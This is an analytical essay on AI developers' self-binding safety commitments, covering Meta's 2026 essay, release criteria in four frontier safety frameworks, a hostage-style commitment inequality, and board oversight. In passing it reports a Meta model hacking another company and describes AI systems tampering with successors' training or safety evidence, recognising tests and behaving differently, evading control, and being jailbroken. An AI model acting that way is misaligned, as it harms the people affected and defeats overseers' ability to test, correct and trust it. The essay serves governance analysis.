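# Self-Binding Commitments by AI Developers: Release Criteria, Independent Boards and Private Modes

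## What a self-binding commitment is and when it binds

AI developers often make promises about their own future conduct. A developer may promise to release a model only after it passes certain safety tests, to give a board or an outside reviewer a say in the decision, to run a service whose conversations its own staff cannot read, or to show unfinished models to a government. A *self-binding commitment* is a promise of this kind, in which the developer restricts its own later choices as well as stating its current intentions. The commitment is *credible* if, when breaking it becomes tempting, the developer will still prefer to keep it or be unable to break it.

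Most attention goes to promises about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. AI companies began making such promises a few years ago. In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and four dealt with public trust, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

### Three undertakings in one essay

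Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay that founder and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg published on 10 August 2026, contains several such promises. Chan and Ortutay (2026) pointed out in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that it came out days after one of Meta's models hacked another company.

Zuckerberg argues that the main danger of superintelligence (AI beyond human capacity) is that one company, government or AI system will hold it alone. He wants to spread it widely, through free or cheap personal agents and open-source models, so that people and institutions check one another. He writes that someone who alone had a superintelligent lawyer would win cases they ought to lose, but that courts would work better than they do today if everyone had one. He doubts that anyone can align a single system with everybody's values, and he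 thinks the most dangerous course is for a lab to train powerful models and keep them for itself. He therefore opposes delay, and thinks that slowing American releases by even a month could add significant risk to American leadership.

The essay contains promises of restraint at different stages of completion. Meta "is implementing" a structure that lets its board of directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. It "will build" a fully private mode in which "even Meta cannot see or grant access to your information". On government access, Zuckerberg only proposes that leading labs hand over training checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and lend technical staff, so that the government can secure critical systems early. He does not say that Meta will do this if the other labs don't.

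Readers quickly overlook these differences in tense. Ten days later, Frazier (2026), in *Manifesto Destiny*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, described the board's review of releases as something Meta already does. The private mode was even further from being in place. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg*, a report from the day of publication, Meta AI's policies then let the company train on nearly every interaction with the service, though it had recently added an incognito mode.

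### Intention, policy, contract, technical inability

Zuckerberg also writes that Meta will resume releasing some open-source models "soon". This is an intention, a description of present plans, and nobody can point to a breach if those plans change. The private mode was also an intention when he announced it.

A policy is firmer, because the company has adopted and published a rule, and outsiders can compare its conduct with the text. But the company wrote the text and can usually rewrite it. The AI developer Anthropic acknowledges this by calling its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks, a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2026). Meta's board power will be at least a policy once it is in place. Whether it is more than that depends on who can take the power back, which is a serious question at a company its founder controls.

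A contract gives someone else the right to sue. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations, and the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained why a company would want it. Without it, the company could not make a believable promise, and so could not borrow or do business with people it might harm. *Conditional Recall* (2025) sums up the well-known weaknesses of contracts as incomplete specification and costly enforcement. Safety promises have a further weakness, because they mostly protect the general public, which has not signed a contract.

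Technical inability differs from all of these because the developer could not break the commitment even if it wanted to. Schelling's examples are the time lock on a bank vault and the sign on a truck announcing that the driver does not control the alarm and lock. A robber gains nothing by threatening a driver who cannot open the doors. A working private mode would similarly leave Meta unable to access its users' conversations, even under pressure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more general version, in which the owner of AI chips could commit them to a set of rules for a fixed period. The owner could not revoke the rules early, and the chips could prove to others that the commitment exists. Inability can be temporary, because a company that wrote the software can change it in the next version.

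### Why a developer would want to bind itself

One motive is commercial. Zuckerberg argues that people will not adopt personal agents unless they trust them with sensitive details, and a company that cannot read those details has an easier case to make than one that promises not to. Meta probably needs this stronger commitment more than most companies, because people who remember its history will heavily discount a bare pledge. Frazier recalls that Meta, then called Facebook, once let users vote on some platform policies but later ended the scheme, and that the Oversight Board it created for content decisions has largely fallen short of expectations. In *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* (2026), Roy Austin, formerly Meta's vice president of civil rights, wondered which Mark Zuckerberg had written the essay.

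Another motive is to forestall regulation. Frazier presents the checkpoint proposal as an alternative to letting the federal government screen frontier models for up to a month before release. A developer that volunteers early access may avoid a compulsory wait. This motive lasts only as long as the threat of regulation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that a US executive order of January 2025 weakened the outside constraint on labs by revoking the previous administration's federal AI safety requirements.

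A developer may also distrust its own later judgement. Zuckerberg writes that he does not want himself or anyone else to be the "sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence is deployed. People who draft release rules when no launch is near can foresee that they will later have to apply them with a launch date approaching. Schelling describes a house buyer whose directors have authorised him to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. Because the seller knows the buyer cannot offer more, the buyer gets the house at his price. Schelling writes that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself", and for an AI developer the adversary is partly its own management a year later.

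### Why the promise gets harder to keep

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott worked out the general form of the difficulty in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), whose first example is a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build houses there and announces that it will not pay for dams. If people believed this, they would stay away. But they can see that once the houses stand there, protecting them will be the government's best choice, so they build, and the army's engineers then put up levees. The plan was best when the government made it but not when the time came to carry it out, even though nobody had changed their mind about what is desirable. The official background to the Nobel Prize (2004) that the two men shared calls this a time consistency problem. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that it can arise without any conflict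 of interest, even in a society of identical households with identical tastes.

Their second example, patents, is closer to the case of AI. The prospect of a patent encourages people to invent, but once the invention exists, it is more efficient to let everybody use it. A release promise works in a similar way. Customers sign up and legislators hold back because of the promise, so the developer gets much of the benefit before it has to give up anything to keep its word.

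That cost is largest when a rival is about to ship. Zuckerberg calls AI probably the most competitive industry in history and says that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". If he is right, a board that holds a model back for two months gives up a great deal, and everyone involved will know it. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, the pressure spreads because rivals can undercut a lab by spending less on safety, so when one lab weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow.

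There is some experimental evidence for this, though it is thin. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up volunteers, 338 of whom were included in the main analysis. The players chose repeatedly between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe just after their opponent had done so, with odds 80 to 90 per cent higher in the baseline case in the fullest statistical models. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. These findings were exploratory,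 and the preregistered hypotheses, about the level of risk and the players' appetite for it, were not supported. Volunteers in a short game may also behave differently from companies. Still, the result fits what developers report.

Anthropic is the clearest case. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes an earlier policy under which the company would stop training if AI reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain of safety. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped that pledge and added an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors". The company argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors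 are blazing ahead". This argument may well be correct, but Anthropic could have made it in almost the same words when it first made the pledge. Kydland and Prescott's work would lead us to expect this pattern.

### Hostages, and a rule for when a promise binds

If the temptation is predictable, the developer can try to arrange in advance that it will lose something if it gives in. Economists call the thing it puts at risk a hostage. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, the paper that made the term standard in economics, observes that credible commitments appear mainly alongside irreversible, specialised investments, which lose their value if the relationship fails. In an example from Raub (2009), *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, an employee posts such a hostage by buying a house next to a new workplace. A developer arguably does the same when it builds a business on customers who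 came for privacy.

Raub gives an exact condition for when a commitment binds. In his model, one party decides whether to trust a second, who then decides whether to honour or abuse that trust and gains more by abusing it. Beforehand, the second party can post a hostage, something he loses if he abuses the trust. If the hostage is worth more to him than the extra gain from abuse, he will honour the trust, and the first party can safely trust him. The model assumes that abuse always leads to the loss of the hostage. An AI developer may break a commitment without being caught, so the hostage's value has to be multiplied by the chance that someone finds out.

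A developer also has more than one way out of a promise. It can break the promise unseen (a *hidden breach*), break it in public (an *open breach*), or change the text first and then do what the old text forbade (a *revision*). Let G be the gain from escaping the promise, d the chance that a hidden breach comes to light, H its cost to the developer when it does, O the cost of an open breach, and R the cost of a revision. The promise binds only if

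$$G < \min(d \times H,\; O,\; R)$$

The commitment binds only if the developer would gain less by escaping it than it would lose by taking the least damaging of the three ways out. Increasing the loss from the other two does not make the commitment bind.

To illustrate with invented numbers in arbitrary units, suppose G = 100, d = 0.2, H = 400, O = 300 and R = 10.

| Case, with G = 100 | Hidden breach (d×H) | Open breach (O) | Revision (R) | Cheapest way out | Does the promise bind? |
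|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 300 | 10 | Revision | No |
| Better detection only (d = 0.5) | 200 | 300 | 10 | Revision | No |
| Revision closed off | 80 | 300 | none | Hidden breach | No |
| Revision closed off and d = 0.5 | 200 | 300 | none | Hidden breach | Yes |

At the starting point the developer revises, pays 10 and gains 100. Auditors who raise the chance of detection to one half achieve nothing by themselves, because the developer was never going to cheat in secret when it could edit the document. If someone closes off revision and leaves detection alone, a hidden breach costs 80 on average and is still worth it. The promise holds only with both changes. (The sum assumes that the developer keeps its gain even when caught. If discovery wiped out the gain as well, say because the developer had to withdraw the model, a hidden breach at d = 0.2 would exactly break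 even.)

Suppose a rival announces a launch and G rises from 100 to 250. In the last row, the developer still loses only 200 from a hidden breach, which is now less than G, so the promise no longer holds. Tests of a commitment under low competitive pressure are therefore weak evidence of how it will hold up in a race.

The Anthropic case seems to fit the first row. The company published a new version of its pledge, so it had no need to break the old one, secretly or openly. The most visible consequence was a round of headlines such as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

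Each quantity depends on how the developer drafts the promise. Outsiders can detect a breach only if they have a baseline to check against. Schelling recalls that in 1950 the agency running the Marshall Plan declared that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. The plan was not believable because the agency had not fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. Release criteria that nobody outside the company has seen would have the same defect. O depends on publicity and precise wording, since a developer can reinterpret a vague promise and deny that there was any breach. A contract doesn't automatically make R high. In Schelling's example, a buyer bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000 for a house, but the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the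 bet.

Kydland and Prescott suggested a more robust way to raise R. They wanted economic rules simple enough that any deviation would be obvious, and they thought new rules might take effect only after a two-year delay. A much shorter delay would be enough for AI developers. If a lead stays valuable for about two months, requiring three months' notice before loosening release criteria would make revising them almost useless for winning that race.

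A developer has good reason not to set H so high that losing it would destroy the company, because it could breach its criteria by accident or be falsely accused of doing so. Raub's basic model implies that a person would post a hostage of any value, since he expects never to lose it. Raub counts this as a flaw, because hostages in real life are usually limited.

### What the inequality omits

The rule treats the decision as a single occasion, whereas developers release models repeatedly. A company that keeps its word on small releases builds trust that it would lose by breaking its word on a large one, and Schelling thought many agreements are enforceable only because the parties expect to deal with each other again. One can add the value of those lost future dealings to H and O. But *Conditional Recall* notes that reputation depends on accurate monitoring and patient players, and Raub warns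 of the "golden opportunity", a single chance so attractive that no later punishment outweighs it. A developer faces such a chance if it believes the next model will settle the race.

The rule leaves out staff as well. Some employees may have joined because of the promise, and they may leak, resign or refuse to do the work if the company drops it. That would make every way of escaping the commitment less attractive, though it is unclear by how much. The rule also assumes that decision-makers do the calculation. In the race experiment, players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk to themselves was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, so heavier penalties may change behaviour less than the rule implies.

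The hardest omission is that nobody knows G in advance, and when the moment comes the developer knows it much better than outsiders do. Halac and Yared (2014) study the same problem in public finance, where a government tempted to overspend privately observes each shock to the economy. A strict rule restrains the government but can't provide for every contingency, so some discretion may be best. Zuckerberg makes a similar case when he asks for close collaboration with the government in place of a "rigid process and review timeline". He argues that extra time sometimes makes a release safer, and that a month's delay sometimes gives away the lead. He may be right about both, but discretion also lowers R, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether a developer is using it for a real emergency or from an ordinary wish to ship first.

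## Release criteria: what must be true before a model ships

Release criteria are the conditions that a model and its safeguards must meet before the developer makes it available. Developers publish them in a document usually called a *safety framework*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a document, including Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI. The terms vary, but most of the frameworks follow similar reasoning. The developer names a harm, describes what a model would need to be able to do to contribute to it, and tests for that ability. If the model has it, the developer adds safeguards and gathers evidence that they work, and then someone decides whether to release the model. Every step requires some judgement, and a developer in a hurry can use that discretion to release a model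 sooner.

### From threshold to decision at Meta

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026) is detailed enough to follow one criterion, the one on help with biological weapons, from start to finish.

Meta includes a harm only if it can describe a causal path to that harm, the harm would be devastating and large in scale, nobody could already cause it without general-purpose AI, and the effects would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three chemical and biological outcomes meet these criteria. The one that demands least of the attacker is the spread of known medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill. Meta imagines small cells using a model to complete laboratory work they would otherwise fail at, or to make a weak attack worse. To help them, a model might need PhD-level proficiency in the relevant specialty and the ability to explain technical material to a non-expert.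 Meta does not publish the detailed steps of these scenarios because it is still weighing transparency against security.

A model reaches the "high" threshold if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to any such scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. It reaches "critical" if continuing to develop it could do the same, or if it would be the essential factor in an attack and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Any other model is "moderate or lower" and can ship. Before the April revision, Meta's main standard was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, so models now reach the thresholds more easily. But the revision also softened Meta's response when they do, changing "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" and "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

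To assess a model's risk level, Meta tests it before adding safeguards and tries to bring out its full capabilities, for instance by training a version that never refuses. If Meta may publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which anyone could then modify), it also trains the model further in the dangerous field to estimate how far an outsider could push it. It withholds some tests from the teams that train the model so that they can't tune it to pass. Where it can, it compares the results with human experts' performance. For biology, though, Meta publishes no score at which a model becomes "high". Two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, assign the level.

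Once a model is rated "high" risk, Meta "will not" deploy it externally without strong additional evidence that the safeguards reduce the risk to moderate, even under attack. The safeguards are mainly trained refusals and systems that block dangerous outputs. In Meta's "illustrative example", the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time on BioTIER, a set of questions touching on information that could support weapons development. It must do so at least 40 per cent of the time against a typical portfolio of adversarial attacks (prompts designed to get round the safeguards).

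These are low bars. A model could give unsafe answers to one question in five without any trickery, and to three in five under attack. Meta can reply that a single benchmark answer does not make a weapon, and it may raise the figures for riskier models. But attackers can try again. If 60 per cent of attacks succeeded and each attempt were independent, two attempts would get an answer 84 per cent of the time. (Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one trick will often resist a similar one, so this overstates the problem.)

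The wording is also ambiguous. Meta asks for 40 per cent "against all adversarial attacks" in the portfolio, which could mean that the model withstands each attack, taken separately, on 40 per cent of the questions, or that it withstands every attack on 40 per cent of them. If there were ten independent attacks, a model that withstood each one on exactly 40 per cent of the questions would withstand all ten on only about one question in 10,000. Outsiders can't tell from the framework which standard Meta has promised.

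Finally, research and product teams review the remaining risk, and the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approves the release, asks for more tests or demands more safeguards. The Chief AI Officer supervises the Director, so in practice one executive probably makes the final decision. Under the framework, Meta's board has only general oversight of compliance, and the power over release criteria that Zuckerberg announced in August would add to its role. The public gets a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", after Meta has made its decision. Meta published one such report, for its model Muse Spark, together with the framework.

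### The same harm at three other developers

OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is meant to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and OpenAI notes that the two may define catastrophe differently. The newer framework counts a harm as severe if a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. For biological weapons, a model enters Tier 2 if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It enters Tier 3 if it can help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a threat without human intervention.

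The 50-death figure measures only the size of the harm. OpenAI still has to judge how likely the harm is, and it does not publish the probability it would accept. By this definition, 51 deaths would be a severe harm whether the chance of them is one in a hundred or one in a million, and a reader cannot tell which of these probabilities would stop a release.

Anthropic also sets separate thresholds for known and new weapons. A model reaches the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. For new weapons, the model would have to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic lists its own commitments separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. For known weapons, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as its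 current ones, which it calls ASL-3. These include classifiers that screen conversations, vetting of users who get exemptions, and rewards for people who find jailbreaks (ways round the safeguards).

For new weapons, Anthropic promises to extend protections of at least the same strength to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry go much further, so that even a well-funded team would be unlikely to get round the safeguards or steal the weights. That would probably require roughly the fourth of the research organisation RAND's security levels. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following these recommendations on its own. So, relative to what Anthropic thinks safety requires, its binding promise is weaker for the more dangerous type of model.

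Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a "critical capability level" at which a model gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A lower level, added in the April version, covers significant but less severe harm. The company sets "alert thresholds" below the critical level to give itself time to respond. If a model reaches the critical level, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must accept it before external deployment.

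| Framework | Trigger for biological weapons | What it then requires | Who judges | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Model could substantially contribute to a named attack scenario | Safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Partly: limits on further development at "critical", and risk summaries for authorities "as appropriate" |
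| OpenAI (Frontier Governance Framework) | Tier 2: meaningful help to novices with known threats | Remaining risk within acceptable levels, with a written justification | Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations; the Preparedness Framework has the details | In some cases, for models getting round oversight |
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Partly: risk reports cover some internal models |
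| Google DeepMind | Help to low- or medium-resourced actors, adding severe harm | Safeguards, plus a safety case at the critical level | "The appropriate governance function" | Not for misuse; yes for high-risk uses of models that speed up AI research or may evade control |

The choice of baseline affects how long a criterion stays effective. If a developer compared each new model with the best one already on sale, every release would seem to add little risk, and a series of small increases could cross any threshold unnoticed. OpenAI avoids this by comparing new models with the tools of 2021, Anthropic (for new weapons) with the AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind partly undoes this later in the process by counting the weak safeguards on other companies' public models as a reason to accept more risk from its own models.

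### Before release

A release criterion does not restrict what a company does with an unreleased model. This gap may be tolerable for biological weapons, since the most likely attackers are outsiders. Google DeepMind argues that background checks and access restrictions adequately address the risk of its own employees misusing a model, and it requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment.

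Other risks come from a developer's internal use of its own models. Anthropic observes that an AI system used heavily within a developer could tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence about its own safety. Meta likewise thinks loss of control may be about as likely in internal use as in any other kind. A framework that checks models only at release misses these risks, because a developer could keep every promise about release while its most capable model spent months writing code and running experiments inside the company.

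The companies have partly closed the gap, mostly through reporting. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already written about. Its regular risk reports must cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Neither requires publication before the work begins. Meta will give "relevant authorities" a summary of risks from internal use, as it sees fit. Google DeepMind's written policy goes further by requiring an internal body to approve high-risk internal uses in advance once a model reaches the relevant capability level, though the company decides which uses count as high-risk.

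### The wording that binds

A commitment worded with "will" can be nearly as weak as one worded with "may" if the rest of the sentence depends on the company's opinion. OpenAI "may" seek the views of outside experts, so it has not committed to consulting them. Google DeepMind "will deem" its safeguards adequate if the evidence suggests that they have reduced the added likelihood of harm "to an acceptable level". It adds that its assessments will often involve subjective analysis and that it weighs safeguards "holistically", balancing safety with innovation. OpenAI likewise decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "holistic judgment". If a model reaches Meta's critical level, Meta restricts access to the weights as far as is "commercially practicable".

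By contrast, Meta's rule on hacking starts with simple security challenges, each of which the model attempts ten times. If the model's chance of at least one success stays below 75 per cent in every category, Meta rates the risk moderate or lower. If it reaches 75 per cent in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk "high" and "will not" go ahead with that deployment until it has finished a set of harder tests. Someone with the test results could see whether Meta had broken this rule. The rule's most useful feature is probably that the deployment stays on hold by default while the evidence is incomplete.

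Even a numerical rule binds a developer only as long as the number doesn't change. When a Google DeepMind model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the dangerous level. If it judges that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the threshold. That could be proper, since an alert that triggers too early needs adjusting, but to outsiders it would look the same as moving the threshold because it was inconvenient.

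Meta's critical level is also logically odd, because a model can be classed as critical when Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment, yet Meta may deploy a critical model once it has mitigated the risk. Models classed as critical for this reason are simply those for which nobody has yet found a safeguard that the two executives accept. The release decision therefore depends on who judges whether a safeguard is sufficient, and in all four companies that person or body is internal.

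A criterion that relies on a judgement of sufficiency is also easier to evade. If the executives approve a model too generously, the company has arguably committed a hidden breach, but there is almost no chance of exposure. Even an investigator who saw all the evidence might conclude only that the executives had been optimistic. The developer doesn't need to revise its criteria because it can judge that the model meets them.

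### A threshold met by expectation

In November 2026 Anthropic used this latitude in the other direction. Its policy has a threshold for AI that automates AI research, which matters because faster research could bring all the other dangers sooner. Under the current text, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, as long as automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling and progress seems likely to accelerate further.

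Anthropic defines the doubling as two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power, and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, so a company whose yearly gain rose from ninefold to 18-fold would be far from doubling its pace. Anthropic compares this pace with progress without significant AI help, using both the rate it would expect and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models. It clarified in April that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough.

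The company had been finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached the threshold. In February it wrote that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of the company's autonomy tests had become saturated, meaning that models scored too near the top for the tests to be informative. METR also mentions an internal survey about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an employee at a particular grade. One respondent never directly said that the chance was below 50 per cent.

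Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced what happened next through Anthropic's filings for its planned share offering. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 9 November it published a safety report on a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which in its view had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors it had determined that the threshold was met, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed in current models. Zinner points out that the statements of 9 and 10 November are compatible, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research. He found no separate announcement in Anthropic's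 newsroom or on its policy page.

There is a good argument for counting expectations, since benchmarks measure existing models and a company that waits for them to confirm an acceleration will add its safeguards late. Anthropic could have waited without breaking its policy if the policy had not included the word "expect". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the line.

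But outsiders cannot check what a company expects. As Zinner notes, Anthropic did not identify the future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It also redacted most of the evidence that the outside evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic used its discretion to declare a threshold met, but the same clause would have let it decide, on the same unpublished forecasts, that it expected an acceleration of 1.9 and did not have to announce anything.

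Admitting that it had reached the threshold also had fairly mild consequences for Anthropic. The policy calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of AI development, systematic checks of Claude's behaviour, internal attacks on the company's own safeguards that work better than its public bounties, and externally reviewed reports. This is a lot of work, but none of it requires the company to stop, and part of it was already complete. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met its goal for internal attacks on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. A company issuing a prospectus also has a reason to disclose risks, since investors may sue over any it leaves out. The declaration would have been a much better test of the policy if the threshold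 had required Anthropic to halt training.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep pace, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its plan for this threshold did not require the pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the pause, that avoiding a loss of control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Here Anthropic seems to have been willing. Its policy contains commitments that can oblige it to delay, but they depend on what its competitors are doing. One of them applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a comparably capable model. Two days after the announcement, Anthropic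 still listed the July version of the policy as the latest, so it had not written the pause into its rules. If the pause rests only on the company's own decision, Anthropic can reverse it without amending anything. A pause in general release also leaves open how much Anthropic uses its new models internally, which is the source of the acceleration.

### How much discretion to allow

Developers' main argument for discretion is that the tests are immature, which is largely true. Meta calls evaluation a "nascent science" and has no fixed set of tests for every model. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Tests become less informative as models approach the maximum score, and some models may recognise a test and behave differently during it. A developer that had promised in 2023 to rely on a particular benchmark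 might now be obliged to release a dangerous model, or at least have no stated ground for withholding it.

Anthropic's experience with its first policy supports this. After a year, it reviewed its compliance and found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that the extra time had improved them. It had also replaced some placeholder tasks with stronger ones, though the policy was ambiguous about whether it had to amend the text first. The policy mentioned a sixfold safety margin between tests, but the company had no technique for establishing one with confidence. It concluded that these lapses had posed minimal risk and that its policies needed more flexibility.

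The same episode is also the best evidence for precise criteria. The public learned that Anthropic was three days late because the policy had set an interval of three months. Had Anthropic promised to test "at appropriate intervals", it would have had no lapse to report, and neither employees nor outsiders could have accused it of one. A precise rule will sometimes be wrong, and its author will look foolish for breaking it over something trivial. But nobody can show that a vague criterion has been broken, so the developer loses nothing by ignoring it when it matters. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the latest version of that company's framework, welcomes several of the changes but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The framework's section on governance is a single paragraph that does not name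 the person or committee that accepts a safety case.

Immature tests justify some discretion, but more to delay a release than to approve one. A good score on an unreliable test is only weak evidence of safety, which is a reason to wait. A developer could publish minimum scores that every release must meet and let its executives use their judgement only to demand more. Some developers already do parts of this. Meta blocks a deployment while its harder hacking tests are unfinished, and OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This approach would sometimes delay models that are safe, and a developer that believes a two-month lead is decisive will find those delays hard to accept. The developer would also have to replace its tests as models become too capable for them, and outsiders would need some way to check that the new tests were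 no easier to pass.

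## Boards of directors and trusts with power over releases

Executives usually decide whether a model meets its release criteria, and they are also responsible for the launch date. A developer can offset this by giving a say to people who oversee the company but don't run it. Meta wants its board of directors to fill this role. OpenAI has given a committee of its parent nonprofit the power to halt releases, and Anthropic has a trust that chooses most of its directors.

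How firmly such a power binds depends partly on which document contains it. All three businesses are Delaware companies. Under Delaware law, a board can pass a resolution at one meeting and reverse it at the next. It can usually rewrite a committee charter (its instructions to a smaller group of directors) just as quickly. Bylaws, the company's internal rules, are a little firmer, though shareholders can change them and the board often can too. The certificate of incorporation is the hardest to alter, because the board must propose an amendment, the shareholders must approve it and the company must file it with the state. Changing a contract requires the other party's agreement. But anyone who can replace the directors can get around most of these obstacles by appointing new ones who support the change.

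### Meta's own directors

The "independent board" in Meta's August essay is the company's ordinary board of directors, which Zuckerberg has long chaired. Its power to "approve" the safety criteria implies that none can take effect without its vote, but its role in each release is only "reviewing" whether the model meets them.

A review could be a vote before launch, or a presentation at the next quarterly meeting, when millions of people are already using the model. Zuckerberg does not say what evidence the directors will see, how long they will have to study it, or whether an unfavourable review stops the release. These details matter because Meta's criteria depend heavily on whether safeguards are good enough. If the directors approve the wording of the criteria and executives then apply it, the executives keep nearly all their discretion.

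Two of the board's committees would be natural choices to hold the new power. Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) makes at least three independent directors responsible for overseeing product compliance, including "Artificial Intelligence development and implementation", but gives them no vote on releases. Meta's *Audit & Risk Oversight Committee Charter* (2024) covers accounting, cybersecurity and other company risks, and does not mention model releases. Both charters took effect in May 2024, so Meta may have amended them since Zuckerberg's announcement. Each says it is not meant to create legally binding obligations "by its own force".

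The privacy charter does give the committee a veto, but over the choice of privacy assessor rather than releases. Under a 2020 order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, an outside assessor reviews Meta's privacy programme. The committee can reject management's proposed assessor, and only a majority of the committee can dismiss one. The assessor also meets the directors without management present. Meta therefore already has an example of a board power with a defined scope and a voting rule, in an area where a regulator required it.

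Meta could have written the release power into its most durable document, its certificate of incorporation, when it was amending it in October. Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026), the notice to shareholders about the change, lists five reasons for it, none of which involves AI models. The reasons concern creating a class of non-voting shares to raise capital and pay staff, making those shares easy to trade, limiting when Zuckerberg can sell his, tying future dividends of the shares to stock-price targets, and keeping his interests in line with other shareholders'.

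The essay names no document that gives the board this power, neither committee charter includes it, and Meta's stated reasons for the new certificate do not mention it. The power may be set out in a resolution, a bylaw or a newer charter, but on this evidence it rests on Zuckerberg's announcement.

The filing also shows how little Zuckerberg needs from other shareholders. Seven investment companies tied to him held about 56.1 per cent of the votes, enough to approve the new certificate alone. They did so in writing on 20 October, without a meeting, and Meta planned to file it with Delaware the next day, to take effect on 19 January 2027. Hoffman (2026) points out in *Meta's new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI* that the new shares let the company raise money without diluting his controlling stake. His control was in no immediate danger. His Class B shares carry ten votes each,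 so Meta would have had to issue roughly 690 million ordinary one-vote shares before those companies' share of the votes fell to half. But the change removes the main way the cost of AI might eventually have weakened his control.

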